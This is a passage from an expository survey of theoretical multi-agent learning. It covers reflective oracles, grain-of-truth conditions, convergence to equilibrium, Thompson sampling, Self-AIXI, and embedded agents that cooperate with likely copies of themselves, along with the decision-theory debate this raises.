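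The closure property ensures that nothing outside the class can be calculated from these forecasts, so they determine exactly the hypotheses in the class. The new predictor can therefore replace the oracle as a description of the class, but only for someone who can look up its forecasts after histories that may never occur. It can do this because Kusum explicitly encoded the whole class in its forecasts. It is an open question whether the original predictor can also describe the class this way, and whether every dominant member of the class can.

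## Do Bayesian agents that share an oracle learn to predict each other?

Players in a repeated game learn to predict each other if each player's prior contains a grain of truth. Broad priors usually lack one, because the players' best responses fall outside them. In 2016 Leike and colleagues used a reflective oracle to build a broad class of hypotheses that includes the players' best responses. Wyeth and colleagues later corrected and extended the result. Most doubts about the construction concern its assumption that all the players consult the same oracle.

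### The strategies in the class

For a fixed reflective oracle O, the class contains every strategy that some program with random bits and access to O can carry out. The oracle completes programs that sometimes fail to halt, so every program defines a strategy. A program can therefore list the whole class, which it couldn't do for the computable strategies alone. Every strategy in the class can also have a positive prior weight.

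The class contains every computable strategy, whichever oracle we choose. It also contains some incomputable strategies, which vary with the oracle. Wyeth and colleagues show that any strategy belongs to the class for some reflective oracle, since there is no restriction on how an oracle completes a program that never halts. No single oracle's class contains every strategy, because each class is countable. It is an open question whether any incomputable strategy belongs to the class for every oracle. If O is limit-computable, so is every strategy in its class.

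### Why best responses stay in the class

Suppose a player knows the game and has the programs of the other players. It finds a best response as follows:

1. It uses the oracle to estimate the probability of each move the others might make, by repeated halving. Combined with the rules of the game, this gives the probabilities in its subjective environment.
2. It estimates the value of each action by searching all possible futures up to some distant step. Rewards after that step can add at most the remaining discount weight. With γ = 0.9, looking 44 steps ahead leaves an error below 0.01, and looking further shrinks it.
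3. It compares the actions by asking the oracle one question, as players do in single-round games, but with the value of the whole future in place of one payoff.

The question is about a machine that outputs 1 with a probability that depends on the difference between the two values. The machine has only estimates of these values, but it can still output 1 with exactly the right probability. It generates a random number between 0 and 1 digit by digit, and improves its estimate of the probability until it is clear whether the random number is smaller.

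The player needs the oracle for step 3 because estimates can never confirm an exact tie. In a tie, either answer from the oracle leads to a best response. The player therefore needs nothing stronger than O, and its best response is in the class.

A deterministic best response also exists, but Leike and colleagues note that it is typically outside the class. A player can't follow the rule "show heads if heads and tails are tied", because it can't find out whether they are tied.

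Wyeth and colleagues first apply this to players who know each other's programs. Each player's program writes down the programs of all the players, including itself, then computes a best response to the others and plays it. The programs only query the oracle about each other, so they all halt. The result is a Nash equilibrium in any computable game, repeated or not. It is also subgame perfect, meaning the players would act optimally even after histories that never occur, so none of them relies on a threat it wouldn't carry out.

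### A program that predicts with its own output

Players who don't know each other's strategies must predict with a mixture over the class. If the prior weights are computable and add up to 1, the mixture is also in the class. But a prior that favours short programs, like Solomonoff's, has weights that one can only approximate from below and that add up to less than 1. Each of the mixture's predictions is then a ratio of two quantities that one can also only approximate from below. Wyeth and colleagues know of no program that outputs actions with these probabilities, so they have no program for the oracle to complete.

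They get around this with a program Q that refers to itself. Let π(h) be the probability that a strategy π gives to the player's actions in the history h, and let ζ be the strategy that results when the oracle completes Q. After the history h, Q outputs the action a with probability

Q(a | h) = Σ w(π) · π(h) · π(a | h) / ζ(h)

where the sum runs over all strategies in the class. Q can approximate the numerator from below. To find the denominator, it asks the oracle about its own output after each shorter history. It never runs itself, so there is no regress. Dividing a rising quantity by one that Q can estimate as precisely as it likes leaves a quantity that Q can still approximate from below, and this is enough for it to output a with the right probability.

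For example, suppose the prior gives weight 1/2 to "always heads" and 1/4 to a fair coin, with 1/4 missing. Suppose also that the oracle gives all of Q's missing probability to tails.

| History so far | Q gives heads | Q gives tails | Missing | ζ gives heads | ζ gives tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| heads | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| tails | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.833 |

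The strategy ζ dominates the whole class. Completing Q never lowers a probability, so ζ(a | h) is at least Q(a | h). Multiplying by ζ(h) cancels the denominator:

ζ(ha) ≥ ζ(h) · Q(a | h) = Σ w(π) · π(ha)

So ζ gives any sequence of actions at least w(π) times the probability that π gives it. In the example, the fair coin gives two tails in a row a probability of 1/4, so ζ must give them at least 1/16, or 0.0625. It gives them about 0.31. After the first tails, the oracle's arbitrary choice accounts for most of ζ's forecast, but ζ still satisfies the bound.

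### Learning in a known repeated game

Each player now predicts every opponent with ζ and plays a best response to those predictions. Since ζ is in the class, so is the best response. Every opponent's ζ therefore dominates that best response, which gives each player a grain of truth about the others.

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then applies to every repeated game of the kind it covers with computable payoffs, so play converges to that of approximate Nash equilibria. The players can have different prior weights.

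The earlier limit on total error applies here too. Suppose a player's prior gives weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to the opponent's strategy, as it roughly would if the shortest program for that strategy were 1,000 bits long. The total expected error is then at most 1,000 · ln 2, or about 693. In a game with two actions, this means the player's forecasts are off by 0.1 or more in at most about 35,000 rounds on average.

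In matching pennies, Wyeth and colleagues conclude that players who care almost only about the current round end up close to flipping fair coins. To see why, suppose they care only about the current round, and that both players' forecasts have become accurate to within 0.1. If the matcher's forecast of heads isn't exactly 1/2, the following happens:

1. The matcher has a unique best response, so it is certain to show one particular side. Say it is heads.
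2. The mismatcher's forecast is accurate, so it gives heads a probability of at least 0.9 and is certain to show tails.
3. The matcher's forecast is also accurate, so it gives tails a probability of at least 0.9. But then the matcher would show tails, which is a contradiction.

The same reasoning applies to the mismatcher, so both forecasts must be exactly 1/2 from some round on. Both players are then indifferent, so the oracle determines their moves. Its odds must approach 1/2 because the forecasts are accurate.

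An exact forecast of 1/2 is less unlikely than it may look, because ζ gives positive weight to the opponent's own program, and that program's moves depend on the oracle's answers. The contrarian program that opposed its own predictor is an example, because the oracle's answers were consistent only if they made the forecast exactly 1/2.

### What the 2016 paper had not proved

Leike and colleagues wrote in 2016 that their construction "immediately" implies Kalai and Lehrer's result. Wyeth and colleagues point out that the 2016 paper didn't prove this or explicitly construct the class of strategies the result requires. The paper's priors were over whole environments, which combine the game and the opponents, while Kalai and Lehrer's theorem is about beliefs over each opponent's strategy.

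The 2016 paper also said all players must know that the others are Bayesian. They don't need to know this, because ζ learns to predict any strategy in the class, whatever reasoning produced it. The paper's main theorem was instead about players who don't know which game they are playing.

### Bayesian players in an unknown game

For unknown games, each player's prior covers all environments that a program with access to the oracle can generate. The other players are part of the environment, so a player doesn't need to know how many opponents it has, or that it has any. The prior includes the player's true subjective environment, so it has a grain of truth. Even so, Leike and colleagues show that Bayesian players can get permanently stuck.

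In their example, two players play matching pennies without knowing it. The matcher repeats the pattern heads, heads, tails, while the mismatcher always shows heads. The matcher wins two thirds of the rounds and the mismatcher wins one third, though either could win every round by responding to the other's pattern.

Suppose that for each hypothesis about the environment, both priors also include a version in which any departure from the player's own pattern leads to zero reward forever. The two versions agree as long as the player keeps to its pattern, so no observation changes their relative weights. If the frightening version has nine times the weight of the harmless one, a player expects at most 0.1 from departing. With γ = 0.9, once the players have learned what happens if they keep to their patterns, the matcher always expects at least 0.63 from doing so and the mismatcher at least 0.29.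 Neither ever departs. (A large enough ratio also keeps them to their patterns from the first round.)

Both players predict what they will see almost perfectly but are nowhere near an equilibrium. In a known game, accurate predictions of actual play are enough to bring play close to an equilibrium, because Kalai and Lehrer can replace the opponents' strategies in their proof with ones that would do what a player fears. This doesn't work if a player fears that the game itself will take away all its future rewards, because no opponent in matching pennies can do that. A matcher who knew the rules would know that flipping a fair coin wins half the time whatever the opponent does.

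The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford summarized the 2016 work as showing that the Bayes-optimal strategy generally does not converge to a Nash equilibrium. This is true for unknown games, but the later theorem shows that play does converge in known repeated games.

### Acting on one hypothesis at a time

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, makes an agent explore more. The agent draws one hypothesis at random according to the current weights, acts as if it were true for a while, and then draws again. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) analyses a version in which the agent keeps each hypothesis for one effective horizon, the number of steps after which only a small share of the discount weight remains. With γ = 0.9 and a share of 1%, this is 44 steps. The share shrinks to zero over time,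 so the agent keeps each hypothesis for longer and longer.

About one time in ten, a player using Thompson sampling in the matching pennies example would draw a hypothesis under which departing from its pattern is harmless. It would then depart, find that nothing terrible happens, and rule out the hypotheses that predicted otherwise.

The proof that this works in general is roughly as follows:

1. As evidence accumulates, the weights settle. Any hypothesis that keeps a positive weight must agree with the truth about what the agent's actual behaviour leads to.
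2. The agent's behaviour includes, with positive probability, the optimal strategy of each of these hypotheses, because it may draw any of them.
3. The remaining hypotheses must therefore also agree with the truth about the results of all these optimal strategies. The truth is one of the remaining hypotheses, so this includes the strategy that is actually best.
4. Whichever hypothesis the agent draws, it is nearly right about both its own optimal strategy and the truly best one. It rates its own at least as highly, so following it is nearly optimal.

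A purely Bayesian agent fails at step 2, because it may never try what some of the hypotheses recommend.

This agent is asymptotically optimal in mean, meaning the expected gap between its value and the highest possible value approaches zero. It can still make mistakes forever, as long as they become rare. In one example, pulling one lever gives the agent a reward of 1/2 in every round. For every k, its prior also includes a hypothesis in which pulling another lever twice in a row leads to something better after round k. The agent can refute these hypotheses one by one, but there are always more, so it keeps testing the other lever. With γ = 0.9, its value in every test is at least 0.045 below the highest possible value at the moment when it should have turned back.

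Thompson sampling can also lose a lot of reward before the agent has learned anything. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 0.95, and one of 100 other levers gives 1 while the rest give nothing. With γ = 0.9, a Bayesian agent stays with the safe lever. Every hypothesis puts the highest reward on one of the other levers, so Thompson sampling tries about 50 of them on average before it finds the right one.

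### What the players achieve

A Thompson sampler belongs to the class of strategies if its prior weights are computable with the oracle and add up to 1. The program Q doesn't remove this condition, because it completes the mixture's forecasts but doesn't provide the weights a Thompson sampler has to draw from.

Every player's class of hypotheses contains every player's subjective environment, including its own. The single-agent theorem therefore applies to all players at once, so for any ε above zero, the probability that a player's strategy is an ε-best response approaches 1. With a limit-computable oracle, the strategies are limit-computable too. The game can be any computable game, including one that never repeats, one where players can't see each other's moves, or one that rewards cooperation.

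This result covers far more games than the theorem for Bayesian players, but its guarantee is weaker in some respects. Play may not stay near an equilibrium in every late round, because the players may keep making rare mistakes. They also may not learn how others would respond to moves that nobody makes, so the equilibrium need not be subgame perfect. Leike and colleagues consider this unavoidable, because players can't learn about parts of a game they never encounter. The result also gives no estimate of how long learning takes.

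A player can satisfy the guarantee and still do badly. Suppose a Thompson sampler plays the repeated prisoner's dilemma against a grim trigger, which cooperates until the sampler defects and then defects forever. While both cooperate, the sampler keeps a positive weight on the hypothesis that its opponent cooperates unconditionally. Sooner or later it draws that hypothesis and defects. Defecting is a best response from then on, so the sampler satisfies the guarantee, but it gets 1 per round instead of 3. A Bayesian player that expected to be punished for defecting would have kept cooperating and getting 3.

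Leike, Lattimore and colleagues acknowledge that traps are a general problem. An asymptotically optimal agent has to try every trap in case there is something valuable inside, and once it is in a trap, every action is equally bad and so counts as optimal. They prove a stronger result for environments in which recovering from a mistake eventually loses the agent little reward. In these environments, the agent's average reward approaches that of the best informed strategy. But this condition is very demanding under geometric discounting, because recovery would have to become faster and faster; a grim trigger clearly doesn't allow recovery at all.

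### How the construction avoids Nachbar's theorem

Wyeth and colleagues restate Nachbar's theorem with four conditions that, in many games, can't all hold at once: learnability, consistency, caution and symmetry, and purity. Purity, which they separate from caution and symmetry, requires every strategy to have a deterministic version in the class that only makes moves the original makes with a probability above some fixed level. The oracle's class meets the other three conditions, so it must fail purity. It is learnable because ζ dominates it, consistent because it contains exact best responses, and cautious and symmetric because it is closed under translating one player's moves into another's.

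Wyeth and colleagues give an example of a strategy with no such deterministic version. They number all the programs that can use the oracle. In round t, the strategy queries the oracle on whether program t would show heads with a probability above 1/2 at that point, then shows tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. If program t is deterministic, the answer is certain, so the strategy is certain to make the other move. Every deterministic strategy in the class is one of the numbered programs, so this strategy is certain to differ from each of them in at least one round.

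Nachbar's proof needs a deterministic version of a player's best response, because only then can an evil twin reliably make the worst reply. In matching pennies, the players best respond with random moves from the oracle. A player that always showed heads when indifferent would do just as well, and an opponent that knew this could exploit it, but no program can follow this rule because none can tell when it is indifferent.

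Purity seems a harmless condition for ordinary programs, since any player who can follow a randomised strategy can also follow a version that always makes the most likely move. This is no longer true with a reflective oracle, because finding the most likely move requires comparing probabilities exactly, and the oracle randomises precisely when they are equal. The class therefore fails the condition because its players cannot always compute the most likely move, not because anyone removed particular strategies by hand.

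### Payoffs drawn at random

Foster and Young's theorem also covers the forecasts of ζ, but it assumes that nature adds a random amount from a continuous range to each payoff. This amount is almost always one that no program can compute, even with the oracle, because there are only countably many programs. The player's best response then lies outside the class, so the convergence theorem no longer applies.

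Wyeth and colleagues add that Foster and Young's argument against exact ties fails when a program can compute the payoffs. The mixture includes programs that sometimes don't halt, and the oracle determines how to complete them. This gives the oracle enough influence on the forecasts to make the two values exactly equal.

Both theorems can hold for the same players. If nature draws their payoffs from a finite grid, however fine, every possible draw is computable and the players learn to predict each other with probability 1. If it draws them from a continuous range, then in games like matching pennies at least one player almost surely never learns to predict the other. The convergence theorem requires computable payoffs, which can be found arbitrarily close to any others but have probability zero under a continuous draw. This restriction seems tolerable for players that are programs, since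 any payoffs written into a program are computable. It is harder to accept if the payoffs are supposed to represent tastes that vary continuously.

### Who chose the oracle?

The most serious objection is that the shared oracle already does part of the coordinating that learning was meant to explain. Fallenstein (2014) described an early version of these agents in *Topological truth predicates*. When a reader asked what happens in games with several equilibria, Fallenstein replied that the question of which one the players reach "gets outsourced to the oracle". The players in that version already know a lot about each other, but the point also applies to players who learn, because they start with an oracle whose answers are already consistent with one another for every game and every pair of programs.

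If two players use different oracles, each player's prior still contains every computable strategy. Each can therefore learn to predict an opponent that always plays the same action, whatever oracle the opponent used to choose it. But an opponent's best response generally depends on its own oracle and need not be computable with the other player's, so the other player's prior is not guaranteed to contain a grain of truth. In matching pennies, the players' forecasts need not stay at exactly the value that makes each player indifferent between heads and tails.

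Sharing an oracle is a much weaker assumption than knowing the opponent's strategy. The players may have different payoffs and prior weights, and they still have to learn from experience which of infinitely many programs they are facing. A limit-computable oracle is fixed by the program that approaches it, so two players could agree on an oracle by agreeing on the text of that program, which could be short. But this has the same weakness as programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves. Two people who separately wrote a program for the oracle might list the queries in different orders, so that their programs approach different oracles.

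Wyeth and colleagues share the doubt. They consider the assumption that everyone uses the same oracle critical but hard to justify. They do find it at least distantly plausible that people reason in a way that resembles a reflective oracle, because people treat others as roughly their equals in computing power and have to stop thinking about each other's thoughts at some point. They suggest, more speculatively, that the shared-oracle assumption might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. An agent predicting its own future actions is an easier case, since it has only one oracle to consult.

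Replacing the oracle with an approximation that real agents could compute may not help. There would probably be many workable approximations, just as there are many reflective oracles, and agents using different ones would again have no guarantee of learning to predict each other. A realistic account would need some process, such as negotiation, by which agents settle on one equilibrium. Another solution would be to find a natural family of oracles in which anything computable with one member is at least approximately computable with every other. Nobody has found such a family, and it is hard to see what would distinguish it, because oracles can complete non-halting programs in any way.

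Predicting an equal looks like a special case of coping with a world too complex to simulate. Reflective oracles clearly help in worlds that contain other users of the oracle, but it is much less clear what else they help with. If they help with very little else, then either they are a poor model of how capable agents reason, or dealing with equals requires machinery that is useless for everything else. The second seems unlikely but possible.

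*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* replaces the reflective oracle, which answers questions about arbitrary programs, with one that answers questions only about the universal mixture, such as whether the mixture gives the next bit a probability above p. This requires a limit on how many questions a program may ask before each output, so agents can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. All the agents still use the same oracle and the same mixture, including its prior weights, so they share even more than the players of Wyeth and colleagues do. The paper compares this mixture to a neural network that is trained on records of agents predicting one another and returns a forecast without simulating any of them. It notes that many AI agents are built on the same underlying model, and for those agents a common predictor is a less far-fetched assumption.

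## What changes when an agent must also predict itself?

The players who share an oracle predict everyone except themselves. They assign no probability to their own next action because they treat it as a choice. But a complete description of another Bayesian player already contains a description of oneself. Suppose Ann has the correct hypothesis about Bob. It has to specify Bob's prior, because his strategy depends on that prior. If the prior contains a grain of truth, it includes Ann's strategy, and so does her hypothesis about Bob, though nothing in it identifies that strategy as hers.

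Ann can predict Bob well without predicting herself. If she also assigns probabilities to her own possible strategies, she can predict her future actions instead of planning them, and she can treat her own action as evidence about what similar agents will do.

### Predicting instead of planning

AIXI searches all possible futures and assumes that it will take the best action at every later step. In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, which replaces most of this search with prediction. One mixture, ξ, predicts percepts, as in AIXI, and a separate mixture, ζ, predicts the agent's own actions. For each available action, Self-AIXI calculates the expected discounted reward if it takes that action now and afterwards behaves as ζ predicts. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward.

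Self-AIXI optimises only one step at a time, but ζ learns to predict its actions from past actions that were themselves chosen by one step of optimisation. Once ζ predicts such actions, optimising one more step has the effect of optimising two, and so on. If all goes well, Self-AIXI ends up behaving like AIXI.

Catt and colleagues needed two assumptions to prove this. The first is a grain of truth about oneself, meaning that the class of strategies ζ averages over must include the one Self-AIXI actually follows. That strategy itself depends on ζ, so the requirement is circular. The same circularity arises when two players predict each other. Catt and colleagues left open whether any suitable class exists. In 2025, Wyeth and colleagues showed that one does, using the class they had built from a reflective oracle, which lets a self-predicting agent have consistent beliefs about its own strategy.

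The second assumption is, roughly, that the agent's predicted behaviour does not fall much further short of the best possible behaviour after an unusual action than after a usual one. Catt and colleagues expected all reasonable classes to satisfy this, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that some do not. For any fixed number of planning steps, there is a universal machine and a computable environment for which an agent with Solomonoff's prior never settles on a best response, even though its prior contains a grain of truth.

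For example, suppose an agent can either take a reward of 0.3 or start a job that pays 1 if the agent finishes it at the next step and nothing otherwise. If ζ assigns a probability of only 0.2 to finishing, starting seems to be worth 0.2 (ignoring discounting), so the agent takes the 0.3. The agent would finish any job it started, but it never starts one, so it never sees the evidence that would correct ζ. An agent that planned two steps ahead would avoid this mistake, but it could make the same mistake with a longer job.

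One remedy is to plan further ahead as time passes. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, instead have Self-AIXI take a random action with a small fixed probability. It then sometimes starts the job by accident and sees itself finish. They prove that this version gets within ε of the best possible value, where ε depends on how often it acts at random. The proof still needs the grain-of-truth assumption, but not the one about unusual actions.

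### Hypotheses that contain the agent

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself, ζ, separate from its beliefs about the world, ξ. Its actions change only ζ, and its percepts change only ξ. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* merges the two. Each hypothesis is a "universe" λ, which gives probabilities for the agent's actions as well as its percepts. The paper calls such agents embedded because they are part of the world they model.

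Let ρ be the mixture of all universes. To see what would follow from an action a after a history h, the agent calculates

w(λ | ha) = w(λ | h) · λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

ρ(e | ha) = Σ w(λ | ha) · λ(e | ha)

The first line applies Bayes' rule to the agent's own action, giving more weight to universes in which the agent was likely to take action a. The second line uses the new weights to predict the next percept e. AIXI skips the first line. An *embedded best response* is a strategy with the highest expected reward under these predictions. ρ must give every finite history a positive probability to avoid division by zero. The paper calls this condition a grain of uncertainty.

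If an agent's prior treats its strategy and its environment as independent, its own action gives it no evidence about the environment, and it behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent. Its behaviour can differ only if the prior links strategy and environment. Such a link makes sense if other agents may resemble this one, either because they share an origin (such as the same genes or the same underlying AI model) or because they found similar solutions to similar problems.

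### The prisoner's dilemma against a likely copy

Suppose an agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma. It thinks the other player is an exact copy of itself with probability 0.6 and an unrelated agent with probability 0.4. It doesn't yet know what it will do, and it considers both actions equally likely for itself and for an unrelated agent. Its prior over the four possible universes is then:

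| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **Agent defects** | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If the agent supposes that it cooperates, only the first row remains, so the other player cooperates with probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If it supposes that it defects, the other player defects with probability 0.8.

Let s be the probability that the other player takes the same action. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating has an expected payoff of 3s, and defecting has one of 5(1 − s) + s, or 5 − 4s. Cooperating is better when s is above 5/7, or about 0.71. With s = 0.8, cooperating is worth 2.4 and defecting 1.8, so the agent cooperates. An agent that didn't update on its own action would expect the other to cooperate with probability 0.5 whatever it did itself. Cooperating would then be worth 1.5 and defecting 3, so it would defect.

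Agents can also discover from play that they are similar. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* considers two players with the same prior who repeat the game but care only about the current round. Each assigns probability α to the hypothesis that both use the same strategy, and the remaining probability to the hypothesis that the two strategies are independent draws from the same list.

For example, let α be 0.1. Suppose the list gives weight 0.1 to constant defection. Nearly all the rest goes to strategies that defect for some number of rounds and then cooperate forever, with half as much weight for each extra round of defection. (Every other pattern gets a tiny weight, so that no move is impossible.) The players then calculate:

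| Rounds of mutual defection so far | Probability of a copy | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 1.52 | 2.62 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 1.53 | 2.36 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.54 | 2.03 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 1.55 | 1.70 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 1.56 | 1.42 |

Both players defect in the first four rounds. Each matching pair of moves makes the copy hypothesis more probable, because two unrelated strategies might well have made different moves. In the fifth round both cooperate, which raises the probability of a copy to about 0.80, and they cooperate from then on. Neither cares about later rounds, so they don't cooperate out of fear of punishment.

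If α is 0.04 instead, they defect forever. The probability they give to facing a copy never rises above about 0.29, and with these payoffs it would have to exceed at least 1/3 for them to cooperate. Constant defection is so common in the list that two unrelated defectors remain a good explanation of the play they observe. The rule is simpler with the paper's own payoffs, which are 3, 2, 1 and 0 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The players then cooperate once they think a copy is more likely than not.

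### Does a simplicity prior favour copies?

The outcome depends on α, so the players need some reason to give copies a high probability. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* argues that Solomonoff's prior provides one. A program for a world with two identical agents can describe the agent once, while a program for a world with two different agents has to describe both. If each description takes 1,000 bits, the first program needs a little over 1,000 bits for its agents and the second about 2,000. The world with copies therefore gets roughly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as much weight as a world with one particular pair of different agents.

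The paper measures the link between a strategy π and an environment ν by

log [ w(π, ν) / ( w(π) · w(ν) ) ]

which is positive if the prior makes the combination more likely than it would be if the two were independent. It proves that Solomonoff's prior always links strategies and environments, whichever universal machine defines it, and that some universes have a link as strong as one likes.

A positive link can also help the agent predict. It lowers the earlier limit on total expected error by exactly the amount in the formula, so a link of 1,000 bits lowers the limit by about 693. The actual error may not fall by as much, since the limit can be loose. For universes with a negative link, the limit rises. But averaged over all universes with their prior weights, the linked mixture predicts at least as well as one that treats π and ν as independent.

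Still, the argument from simplicity doesn't make α large by itself. Each world with two different agents gets very little weight, but there are very many such worlds. If it takes c extra bits to specify that the second agent is a copy, all the worlds with copies together get a share of roughly 2⁻ᶜ, however long the agents' programs are. The length matters later, when both players have made the same complicated series of moves. Few unrelated pairs would have done this, so a copy becomes the best explanation. If both players have only ever defected, the evidence for a copy is weaker, because more unrelated pairs would have done the same. The proof that the prior links strategies and environments also doesn't show whether the link is strong enough to push s above 5/7 in a particular game.

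### Equilibrium when deviations are evidence

In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by deviating while the others' strategies stay fixed. An embedded agent doesn't hold them fixed, because taking a different action would change its beliefs about them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* therefore defines two other kinds of equilibrium.

In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each player's strategy is an embedded best response to its own mixture, and each mixture gives the right probabilities for how the game will go. In the ε-version, these probabilities may be off by up to ε. Players may disagree about what would follow from an action that nobody takes.

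An *embedded equilibrium* removes this disagreement. The players all use the same distribution q over the universes they consider possible, which might include only those in which they run the same program. The true probabilities determine what follows from any action that a player takes with positive probability, and q determines what follows from the other actions. Each strategy must be a best response under these probabilities.

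Mutual cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma can be both a subjective embedded equilibrium and an embedded equilibrium. Suppose a player gives probability 1 − δ to both cooperating and δ to both defecting. However small δ is, the player is certain that if it defected, the other would too. As δ shrinks to zero, the player becomes certain, correctly, that both will cooperate, but still expects defecting to yield 1, the payoff when both defect, instead of 5, the payoff for defecting alone. Mutual cooperation is therefore a subjective embedded equilibrium, and it is also an embedded equilibrium if q links the players' actions in the same way. It is not a Nash equilibrium. Nor is it a correlated equilibrium, because there a player who ignores advice from a common source doesn't expect this to change what the others do.

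Every Nash equilibrium is an embedded equilibrium for a q that keeps the other players' strategies fixed. Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective equilibrium, but some subjective equilibria are not embedded equilibria, because players may have incompatible beliefs about deviations.

The convergence theorem covers repeated games in which everyone sees all moves. Suppose each player's mixture dominates the true universe and gives every history a positive probability, and each player plays an embedded best response to its mixture. Then for every ε > 0 there is a time after which, with probability greater than 1 − ε, the players are in an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium of the rest of the game. The proof again uses the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, this time applying it to predictions of everyone's moves, including the player's own. If all the players have the same mixture, their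 play also comes close to that of an approximate embedded equilibrium. If their priors contain no links between strategies, Kalai and Lehrer's result about Nash equilibria holds again.

The grain of truth is harder to secure when an agent must also predict itself. The true universe contains the agent, whose actions depend on its prior, so changing the prior also changes the universe that the prior must include.

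In games with unknown rules, the theorem has a much weaker counterpart, because any deterministic strategies form a subjective embedded equilibrium under some beliefs. For example, each player might believe that any departure from its strategy would end all rewards. An ordinary Bayesian player can also cooperate with a copy of itself in such a game if its prior includes an environment that copies its moves. It makes the same choices as the embedded player in the repeated example, but wrongly believes that its cooperation causes the copy to cooperate.

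### An oracle for the mixture itself

If the universes are ordinary programs, an embedded agent lies outside its own class for the same reason AIXI does. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* solves this either with the completed programs of a reflective oracle or with the oracle that answers questions only about the agents' common mixture ρ. The paper calls ρ a reflective universal inductor because programs in the mixture can query the oracle about ρ itself. As with a reflective oracle, an answer may be random if the probability equals the threshold. The paper proves that such a mixture exists for any universal prior whose weights a program can approximate from below.

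The main conceptual difference between a reflective oracle and the inductor is how they treat programs that never halt. The oracle fills in their missing output probability arbitrarily, which affects the forecasts. The inductor leaves it out, as Solomonoff's prior does.

The limit on questions also keeps these agents from comparing two values exactly. They can only approximate the best action, but they can look further ahead and reduce their error over time. The paper proves that agents of this kind belong to their own class and approach an approximate subjective equilibrium. The inductor requires a shared prior, but even that may not determine the agents' forecasts, because the paper leaves open whether more than one inductor is compatible with a given prior.

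### Is it rational to cooperate with a copy?

Evidential and causal decision theorists can both accept the probabilities in the one-round example, where an agent that learned it had cooperated should expect a likely copy to have cooperated too. They disagree about whether the agent should use these probabilities to choose. Under evidential decision theory, the agent takes the action it would be most pleased to learn it had taken. Under causal decision theory, it ignores this evidence when choosing, because its cooperation doesn't cause the copy to cooperate.

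The best argument for the causal side is that defecting earns a higher reward whatever the copy does. The embedded agent's own hypotheses support this, because in each universe of its repeated-game mixture, the players choose independently once the history is fixed. A player who cares only about the current round is therefore certain that defecting would earn more in whichever universe it inhabits, yet it may cooperate. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes such agents as acting as if their actions decided which universe they live in. To a causal theorist, this is the same mistake as giving up chess to avoid heart disease when a gene causes both the disease and a love of chess.

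Evidential theorists often reply that chess players already know how much they like chess, so playing another game tells them nothing new about their genes. An agent facing its copy has no such knowledge, because it doesn't know where its reasoning will lead until it has finished. The evidential theorists' best argument is that two exact copies running the same deterministic program can't take different actions, so they can get 3 each or 1 each, but never 5 and 0. Two causal agents get 1 each. In Newcomb's problem, a causal theorist can blame the predictor for rewarding irrational people, but here there is no predictor, and each agent does badly only because its copy reasons as it does.

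A causal theorist can answer that an agent whose copy will defect would get 0 by cooperating, so defecting is still the better choice. The agent may wish that both had been built differently, but it can't choose that. David Lewis defended defection in 1979. Against this view, the philosopher Arif Ahmed has constructed cases in which causal decision theory leads to choices that are inconsistent over time, while evidential decision theory doesn't.

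For exact copies, the evidential argument seems stronger, because the causal calculation gives weight to outcomes the agent knows are impossible. The evidential argument weakens quickly as the copies become less exact. Once the players can differ, the agent has to estimate s, and an agent that cooperates because it overestimated s gets 0 if its opponent defects.

An agent that predicts itself can still be a causal agent. It could have universes as its hypotheses but change their weights only in response to percepts, and it would then defect in the one-round example. The paper favors the evidential version partly because it allows more cooperation, and partly because the prediction models now common in machine learning estimate conditional probabilities and can't easily represent interventions. These are good reasons to study evidential agents, but they don't show that such agents choose rationally.

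### Agents that predict only their own rewards

Kim and Lee describe an agent, AIQI, that directly predicts how much discounted reward will follow each action, without modeling its environment or its own strategy. It takes the action with the highest prediction, except that with a small fixed probability it acts at random. If several such agents have a discount factor of γ = 0.9, then under the conditions of the proof each can get within 0.1 of a best response by predicting its rewards over the next 73 steps, rounding them down to a multiple of 1/2,000, and acting at random once in 2,000 steps on average.

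These agents still face the grain of truth problem. An agent's future rewards depend on its strategy, which depends on its predictions. Its class of reward predictors must therefore contain the one that is correct when the agent acts on its mixture over that class. With several agents, this predictor must also be correct given the strategies of all the others, which depend on their own mixtures. Kim and Lee assume that every agent meets this condition. They then prove that, with probability 1, from some time on every agent always plays an ε-best response to the others, so together they are in an ε-Nash equilibrium. To meet the condition, they suggest using a reflective oracle and letting each class contain every reward predictor that can be estimated with it. The oracle must also be able to handle the game.

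This guarantee is stronger than the one for Thompson sampling, which allows rare mistakes forever. But AIQI does no better against an opponent playing grim trigger in the prisoner's dilemma, because sooner or later AIQI defects at random and the opponent defects in every round after that.

Kim and Lee's theorem also applies to exact copies. If the copies care almost only about the current round of a prisoner's dilemma, they end up defecting nearly all the time, because each makes its random moves independently of the other. An embedded agent that always cooperates with its copy never tests the belief that if it defected, its copy would too. If it sometimes defected at random, it would usually see the copy cooperate in the same round, and would learn to expect a payoff of 5 from defecting. An evidential theorist can object that a random slip isn't a decision, so it isn't evidence of what the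 copy would do if their shared reasoning favoured defecting. But to act on this objection, an agent would have to distinguish its slips from its decisions, which it can't do if it bases its forecast only on the history and the action taken.

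## Can an agent do without a hypothesis that describes the other fully?

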